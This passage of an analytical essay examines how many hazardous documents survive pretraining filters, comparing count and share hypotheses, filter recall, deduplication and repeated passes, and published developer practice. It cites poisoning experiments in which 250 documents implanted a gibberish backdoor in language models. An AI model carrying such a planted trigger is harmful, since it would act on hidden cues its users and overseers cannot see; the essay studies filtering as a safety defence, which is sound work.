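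The team also trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve of loss against Spanish tokens. They needed the curve to judge an alternative to filtering called Selective Gradient Masking. This method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, lets text labelled as Spanish change only that part, and deletes the part after training. Unlabelled Spanish text also tends to change the reserved part more than the rest, so deleting that part removes much of what the model learned from this text too.

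A model trained with the masking method on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The second number divided by the first, which the team calls leakage, was about 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but this trend applies only to masking. For filtering, leakage is 100% at every model size by definition, because an ordinary model learns normally from every document that survives.

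The paper therefore doesn't measure whether filtering gets harder as models grow. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate filters, but they base this on the near-constant count of poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which involved a much simpler behaviour. The masking result shows that the same surviving text can have very different effects depending on how a developer trains the model. A limit on surviving documents that suits one training method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

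### Foreign languages in English corpora

For years, developers have accidentally run a version of this experiment by training well-known models on corpora that were supposed to contain only English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier on every line of several of these corpora, and on a large sample of C4. C4's creators had already used a classifier to remove other languages, so the foreign text still in it is text that the filter missed.

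Less than 1% of the text was in languages other than English, but the corpora were so large that this came to as many as 406 million tokens. The models acquired some ability in many of these languages. In one test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a model's internal activity. For RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, accuracy in a language correlated with the amount of that language in the corpus, at about 0.6 for the smaller version and 0.7 for the larger one. Similarity to English was a weaker predictor of accuracy.

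The table compares three models. The foreign totals are the paper's estimates, and most of the Spanish figures are calculated from its counts. The final column gives accuracy on Spanish parts of speech.

| Model | Foreign tokens | Foreign share | Spanish tokens | Spanish share | Spanish accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.3 million | 0.05% | 0.23 million | 0.008% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | 222 million | 0.78% | 40 million | 0.14% | 97.7% |
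| T5 | 406 million | 0.22% | about 42 million | about 0.03% | 97.2% |

Across all languages, RoBERTa did much better than T5 on this test, although T5's corpus contained nearly twice as many foreign tokens. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggest that one reason is the larger share of foreign text in RoBERTa's corpus. The result would favour the share hypothesis more clearly if T5 had not also replaced many characters from other alphabets with a marker for unknown text. About 40% of T5's tokens in Greek and Arabic were such markers, while RoBERTa had none, so T5 could learn little from much of its foreign text.

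Spanish largely avoids this problem, because T5 could process almost all of it. The two corpora contained about the same amount of Spanish, but it made up about a quarter as large a share of T5's corpus. The models were nearly equally accurate, as the count hypothesis predicts. This is weak evidence, because the larger version of RoBERTa scored only 93.2% in Spanish, so scores for a single language can vary by several points for other reasons. The models also differed in design and may have made different numbers of passes through their corpora. The test was also easy, since giving each word its most common part of speech scored 90.7%.

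Blevins and Zettlemoyer note that retraining the models on text verified as entirely English would confirm the effect of the foreign text. They doubt that anyone could verify a corpus this large, because language classifiers make mistakes and checking by hand would take too long. Even successful retraining would reduce the count and the share to zero together, as the deletion experiment of Kandpal and colleagues did.

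### The missing experiment

None of these studies fixed the number of documents that survived a filter while varying the size of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues kept the corpus the same size. In the medical study, the model, the corpus and the number of surviving documents grew together. Shilov and colleagues varied the Spanish text and kept the English fixed, which is the reverse of the comparison needed here. *Hubble* used the right design, but with planted copies of chosen passages instead of documents that a filter had missed.

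As with real facts, the main obstacle is keeping the extra text free of the chosen subject. Researchers could choose a subject newer than the rest of the corpus. If all the other text dated from before 2020, for example, none of it could report the results of a sports tournament held in 2024. They would collect pages about the tournament, run a realistic filter over them, and use only the pages it missed as survivors. They would then know exactly how many survivors each corpus contained.

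Researchers would train models of one size, say 1 billion parameters, on each combination of surviving page count and corpus size below. The table gives the surviving pages' share of each corpus, assuming 1,000 tokens per page.

| Survivors | 20 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.0004% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 50,000 | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

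Under the count hypothesis, models in the same row should know equally much about the tournament. Under the share hypothesis, the three models with a share of 0.01% should match. If the truth lies in between, the results would give a value for α, the exponent for corpus size. Suppose a model needs k times as many survivors in the largest corpus as in the smallest to learn the same amount. The largest corpus is 25 times the size of the smallest, so

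α = log k ÷ log 25

If a model learned as much from 10,000 surviving hazardous documents in the largest corpus as from 2,000 in the smallest, the ratio of the two counts, k, would be 5 and the exponent α would be 0.5. An α of 0.1 would mean a k of only 1.4. To detect a difference that small, the researchers would need to test several intermediate counts and use at least three random seeds for each combination of count and corpus size.

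For a fair comparison, each model should complete its own full training run, because a checkpoint from a longer run has a different learning rate. The surviving documents should be spread evenly through each corpus. The tests should include factual questions and the loss on unseen pages about the tournament, since the loss can reveal a small amount of learning even when the model answers the questions at chance. A model trained without any of the surviving documents would show how much can be guessed from older tournaments.

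Two additions would make the results more useful for filtering. The first would use both unrelated extra text, such as computer code, and related extra text, such as older sports reporting, to test whether related text dilutes the surviving pages, helps the model understand them, or both. The second would replace the pages the filter missed with a random sample of all the tournament pages. Missed pages may use fewer technical terms or mention the subject only briefly, so a model might learn less from them than from the same number of typical pages.

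A well-funded research group could afford the experiment. The nine runs in the table would together process 1.86 trillion tokens. By the formula O'Brien and colleagues used for their own training compute, this would take about half as much computing power as training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, or about one and a half times as much with three seeds. Repeating the grid at 8 billion parameters would take eight times as much computing power, but would show whether larger models are less sensitive to dilution.

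## What a percentage tolerance allows in a trillion-token corpus

Nobody has measured how the number of surviving documents a model needs to learn hazardous material changes as its corpus grows, but developers already train on trillions of tokens and have to accept that some hazardous text will survive filtering. At that scale, a percentage that sounds strict can allow thousands of documents. A developer that limits hazardous text to 0.0001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus accepts 15 million tokens of it. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so this limit would allow about 8,900 documents of that length. The 250 documents that implanted their gibberish backdoor would make up about 0.0000028% of the corpus, one thirty-sixth of the limit.

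| Corpus (tokens) | Documents allowed at 0.0001% | Share of 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 7 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion | 155 | 0.00016% |
| 1 trillion | about 600 | 0.000042% |
| 15 trillion | about 8,900 | 0.0000028% |

The percentage limit allows 250 documents in a corpus of 420 billion tokens, fewer in a smaller corpus and more in a larger one. The number also depends on document length, since 15 million tokens could be 75,000 forum posts of 200 tokens each or 1,500 papers of 10,000 tokens each.

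### From recall to survivors

A filter's recall gives the number of survivors only in combination with the amount of hazardous text in the corpus:

survivors = documents × hazardous proportion × (1 − recall)

Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents averaging 1,500 tokens, or 15 trillion tokens in total, and 1 document in 100,000 is hazardous, or 100,000 documents. A filter with 99% recall removes 99,000 of them and leaves 1,000. At 1,680 tokens each, the remaining documents make up about 0.000011% of the corpus, well within the 0.0001% limit. A filter with only 92% recall would also meet that limit. Leaving no more than 250 hazardous documents would require at least 99.75% recall.

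The table gives the number of surviving documents for other values. O'Brien and colleagues measured the second recall figure for their strict filter.

| Hazardous proportion | 90% recall | 98.21% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 179 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,790 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 17,900 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

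The hazardous proportion is the less certain of the two inputs because it depends heavily on what the developer calls hazardous. In the final training stage, *Deep Ignorance* used a two-step filter that removed 4.96% of documents as on-topic. At that proportion, nearly 5,000 times the one in the example, 99% recall would leave about 5 million survivors. But the filter targeted a broad body of dual-use biology, and that stage was rich in scientific papers, so 4.96% is a poor guide to how common truly dangerous documents are.

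High recall is also hard to prove. If a filter catches every document in a labelled test set of n hazardous documents, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Showing 99.75% recall would therefore take about 1,200 hazardous test documents with no misses, and they would have to resemble the hazardous documents in the corpus. Finding them by random sampling is slow, because a million documents from the example corpus would include only about ten hazardous ones.

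Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, offers a partial solution from a different kind of filter. The company's software for converting scanned pages to text occasionally got stuck repeating itself. These failures were too rare for a random sample to measure the recall of the filter that detected them, so Reflection sampled more of the pages where failures were likely, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection. A developer could do the same for hazardous documents if it had some sign of where they were likely to be, but the documents most likely to escape the filter may show no such sign.

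### Whether hazardous text grows with the corpus

If the hazardous proportion and the filter's recall stayed the same, a corpus ten times larger would have 10,000 surviving hazardous documents instead of 1,000. Their share would not change, so the larger corpus would meet any percentage limit that the smaller one met. But the hazardous proportion may change with corpus size. If the number of hazardous documents grew only as the square root of corpus size, about 3,200 would survive. If the smaller corpus already held every hazardous document available, 1,000 would still survive, and their share would fall to a tenth of what it was.

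Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts tend to be common in corpora from different sources, which suggests that adding web text adds documents about nearly everything. But their correlations compare how facts rank by frequency, not how much text there is about each. Specialised technical text is also limited, so a developer that has already collected most of it can expand the corpus only with other material. Adding computer code would add almost no hazardous biology, but adding a large archive of scientific papers could raise the proportion of hazardous documents.

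Curation can reduce the number of hazardous documents while increasing their share of the corpus. Reflection sorted its web pages into mathematics, code, other science and technology (STEM), and general English, leaving non-English pages aside. It then removed duplicates and low-quality pages, using different rules for each group. General English shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion, while STEM shrank only from 6.9 trillion to 2.3 trillion. STEM therefore rose from about 6% of this web text to 24%. If hazardous pages were removed at the same rate as STEM text overall, their number would have fallen by two-thirds while their share nearly quadrupled. The corpus would then seem safer to a developer who limits the count, but less safe to one who limits the share.

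### The same 1,000 survivors, arranged two ways

The total number of surviving documents doesn't determine how often the model is trained on any one fact. The 1,000 survivors might include two documents on each of 500 facts, or 500 documents on a single fact and one on each of 500 others.

The straight line through BLOOM's recall results gives a rough estimate for both arrangements. BLOOM's generation of models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, so the last column assumes that the new corpus is 40 times larger than the one that produced those results. Under the share hypothesis, that much dilution lowers recall by 16 points.

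| Documents on a fact | Recall, count hypothesis | Recall, share hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | about 0% |
| 2 | 18% | 2% |
| 500 | 42% | 26% |

In the scattered arrangement, with two documents on each fact, the model would recall about 90 of the 500 facts under the count hypothesis and 10 under the share hypothesis. In the concentrated arrangement, it would have a 42% chance of recalling the repeated fact under the count hypothesis, along with about 75 of the others. Under the share hypothesis, it would have a 26% chance of recalling the repeated fact and would recall none of the others. The scattered arrangement could therefore teach the model more facts, but the concentrated one makes it much more likely to learn the repeated fact, which is worse if that fact is the one missing step in a dangerous procedure.

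The estimates for one or two documents extrapolate beyond the BLOOM figures and could be badly wrong. They might be too high, because some questions are guessable or have support elsewhere in the corpus. They might also be too low, because only a third of the documents that Kandpal and colleagues checked contained enough information to answer the question. Two documents that both state a fact may therefore teach a model as much as about six of the documents on that curve, which would put recall at 23%.

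The capacity theory of Gu and colleagues leads to a very different answer for the scattered facts. Their 410-million-parameter model began to learn biographies that appeared about once every 380 million tokens. The table extends that threshold to larger models and a 15-trillion-token run, using both the exponent the team measured and the lower exponents implied by its main biography runs.

| Model | Exposures needed, exponent 1.152 | Exponent 0.75 | Exponent 0.6 |
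|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | about 1,300 | about 4,300 | about 6,600 |
| 70 billion parameters | about 110 | about 840 | about 1,800 |

Two documents are far too few in every case. Five hundred would be enough only for the larger model with the highest exponent. These numbers are extrapolated from a small model across a 170-fold increase in size, so they are useful mainly for the contrast with the recall curve. The theory predicts that the model learns nothing from the scattered surviving documents, while the curve suggests that it learns some of their facts. Both could be right if the threshold varies widely between facts.

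### Repeated passes and favoured sources

Developers often train a model on their best sources more than once. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion unique ones. The average STEM token appeared 2.11 times and the average English web token 1.51 times, while the run used only part of the multilingual web text. If all 1,000 surviving documents were in the STEM data of a similar run, they would produce 2,110 exposures. A fact found in two documents would get about four exposures, and one found in 500 would get 1,055, which exceeds the middle estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model.

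Favouring STEM would more than double the survivors' exposures but raise their share of training tokens by only 22%, because the whole of Beam's corpus was repeated 1.73 times on average. A percentage limit would therefore barely reflect the increase in exposures.

Choosing documents by quality can have a larger effect. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models, put 35 documents of benchmark questions in a corpus and checked how four quality classifiers ranked them. One widely used classifier ranked them so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a leaked question about 20 times as likely to appear in a given batch. The paper's own classifier did not noticeably favour them. Hazardous documents written like textbooks or exam answers might be favoured in the same way.

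In the worst case, these effects multiply. Suppose the 10 billion documents are the top 5% of a pool of 200 billion, and every hazardous document in the pool ranks in that top 5%. At the original proportion, the pool holds 2 million hazardous documents, and 99% recall leaves 20,000 of them. If each one appears 2.11 times in training, that makes 42,200 exposures, compared with 1,000 in the simple example with the same recall.

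Timing also matters, because the models in *Hubble* best retained passages from the last quarter of training. Many developers finish with a short stage rich in technical text. If 100 surviving documents of 1,680 tokens each fell in a final stage of 50 billion tokens, they would make up 0.00034% of that stage, more than three times the limit. Averaged over a 15-trillion-token run, they would make up about 0.000001%, far below the limit. A percentage limit would need to apply to each stage separately to catch this concentration.

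### Where the poisoning comparison breaks down

The figure of 250 comes from documents that all taught the same association, so it can't be used as a ready-made limit on survivors. A thousand survivors on 500 subjects average only two documents per subject, and many may not state a complete fact. At the rate Kandpal and colleagues found, only about 165 of 500 survivors about one fact would state it. Filtering may make survivors even less informative, because it tends to miss documents that mention the subject only briefly.

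Other differences make surviving hazardous documents more dangerous than the comparison with backdoor experiments suggests. Scientific text elsewhere in the corpus can help a model make sense of a hazardous fact, while nothing in an ordinary corpus helps it learn an arbitrary trigger. A model might also piece together a procedure from several incomplete documents. The backdoor experiments did not test this, because each poisoned document contained everything the model was meant to learn.

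Survivors can also resemble poisoned documents when they are copies of one another. A filter gives identical pages the same score, so if it misses one copy, it misses them all. Copies are common on the web. Reflection had already removed exact copies from its web text, and removing duplicates and near-duplicates then cut it from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion. Without this step, a single missed page could easily account for hundreds of survivors. Filters can also miss a whole topic if its vocabulary is unfamiliar, which would leave many documents about the same few facts.

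The 250-document result is therefore most relevant to a cluster of survivors that repeat one fact, and much less so to a scattered total.

### Four ways to state the limit

A developer could limit the share of tokens that come from surviving hazardous documents, the total number of those documents, how often the model sees each hazardous fact in training, or what the finished model can do. The table shows how changes to the example corpus affect the first three measures, starting from the arrangement with 500 documents on one fact.

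| Change | Share of tokens | Total survivors | Exposures to the most common fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000011% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Ten times more text, all of the new text unrelated | 0.0000011% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Ten times more text of the same kind | 0.000011% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Two passes over the whole corpus | 0.000011% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two passes over the survivors' sources, one over the rest | up to 0.000022% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
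| Survivors rearranged as two per fact | 0.000011% | 1,000 | 2 |

A percentage limit makes most sense where facts compete for a model's capacity. Gu and colleagues' small model learned almost nothing from about 3,000 exposures to each biography when biographies were too small a share of the data, yet a limit of 250 exposures would have ruled out that corpus. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives further support for a percentage, because filters with a roughly constant miss rate became more effective as models and corpora grew together. A percentage limit is also easier to meet as a corpus grows. A filter with constant recall can meet it at any scale, as long as the hazardous proportion doesn't rise. To meet a fixed count in a corpus ten times larger, the filter has to miss one-tenth as large a proportion of the hazardous text, which usually means discarding more harmless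 text.

But the theory that best supports a percentage limit also implies that the limit must tighten as models grow, because the threshold frequency falls. A developer that keeps the same percentage for a larger model is effectively loosening the limit. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts 14 times rarer, so a limit of 0.0001% for a 7-billion-parameter model would have to fall to about 0.000007% for a 70-billion-parameter one. With the lower exponents, the limit would still have to be four to six times stricter.

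A fixed limit on the total number of surviving hazardous documents does not loosen as the corpus grows, so it is the safer choice while the effect of dilution on hazardous knowledge remains unmeasured. It is also easy to understand. However, a passing mention counts the same as a detailed manual, and the limit does not account for repeated training passes over the same document. Meeting it may also require a developer to discard a lot of useful science to remove documents that would have taught the model nothing.

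**Exposures per fact** is the measure closest to what the recall curves and theories describe, and removing duplicates improves it. Counting is feasible for simple facts. Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on one 128-core machine to identify the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. At roughly four bytes per token, a 15-trillion-token corpus is about 60 terabytes, which 30 such machines could process in the same time. Listing the facts is harder. A complete list of dangerous ones would itself be dangerous, and much hazardous knowledge consists of procedures and judgement that a pair of entities can't represent. A developer could instead group the surviving documents by topic and limit the largest groups, but it would first have to find them.

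The most direct limit is on what the model knows, as measured by tests. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) chose a filter setting by comparing the scores of models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. Their setting lowered accuracy on questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. That removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the team's tests of harmless ability.

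Their results also show that a high score on labelled documents does not guarantee effective filtering. One classifier scored highest on test documents that the team had generated with a language model, but adding it as a second step to a slightly lower-scoring one made filtering worse. The model trained on the resulting data answered the weapons questions slightly more accurately than the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated documents differed from real pretraining text.

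However, the result arrives only after training, when correcting a mistake is expensive. A developer can test small models first, but must then choose whether to preserve the count or the share of surviving documents. When Reflection runs small experiments, it shrinks each dataset in proportion to the length of the run, so that a small model repeats its data as often as the final one will. An experiment with one-hundredth of the tokens would contain about 10 of the 1,000 survivors. That is a fair test of the leak if the share determines learning. If the count does, the experiment greatly understates the danger, and the developer should include all 1,000. Running both versions would be cheap, and any difference between their results would suggest how much the choice matters.

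A limit on surviving documents, whether a number or a share, suits only the training method it was designed for. Shilov and colleagues cite two earlier methods that confine unwanted knowledge to a removable part of a model and still worked when only half of the harmful samples had labels. In the example corpus, that would leave 50,000 hazardous documents unlabelled. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that uses the removed text to train a model against learning the subject. Documents that the filter misses stay in ordinary training and are not used in this extra step, so the step can counteract them only if its effect spreads to text it did not include. *DETER* does not systematically vary the classifier's quality, so the number of misses the method can tolerate is unknown.

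### What developers have published

Developers rarely publish enough to calculate how many hazardous documents survive filtering. In August 2025, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) stated that some companies reported filtering their data for safety but none described how. The paper gives a recall figure for its own filtering and explains that the team chose to remove too much rather than too little.

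Chen and colleagues give a classifier score, F1, instead of recall. F1 combines recall with precision, the proportion of flagged documents that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The chosen classifier scored 0.94, which is consistent with any recall from 89% to 100%. Between zero and about 11,000 of the 100,000 hazardous documents in the example would therefore survive.

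Reflection's 2026 report says the company removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from Beam's pretraining data, and that future filtering will target individual harms. It gives no recall for these safety filters, although it reports that the filters for scanned pages caught 92.0% of repetition errors and 96.5% of blank pages. Reflection applies its safety framework to the finished model, and it rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model did not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models.

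Anthropic's published detection rate of 94.8% for nuclear-weapons content is for a classifier that screens users' questions, not training documents. None of these sources gives a tolerance for hazardous documents that survive filtering, either as a number of documents or as a percentage of the corpus.
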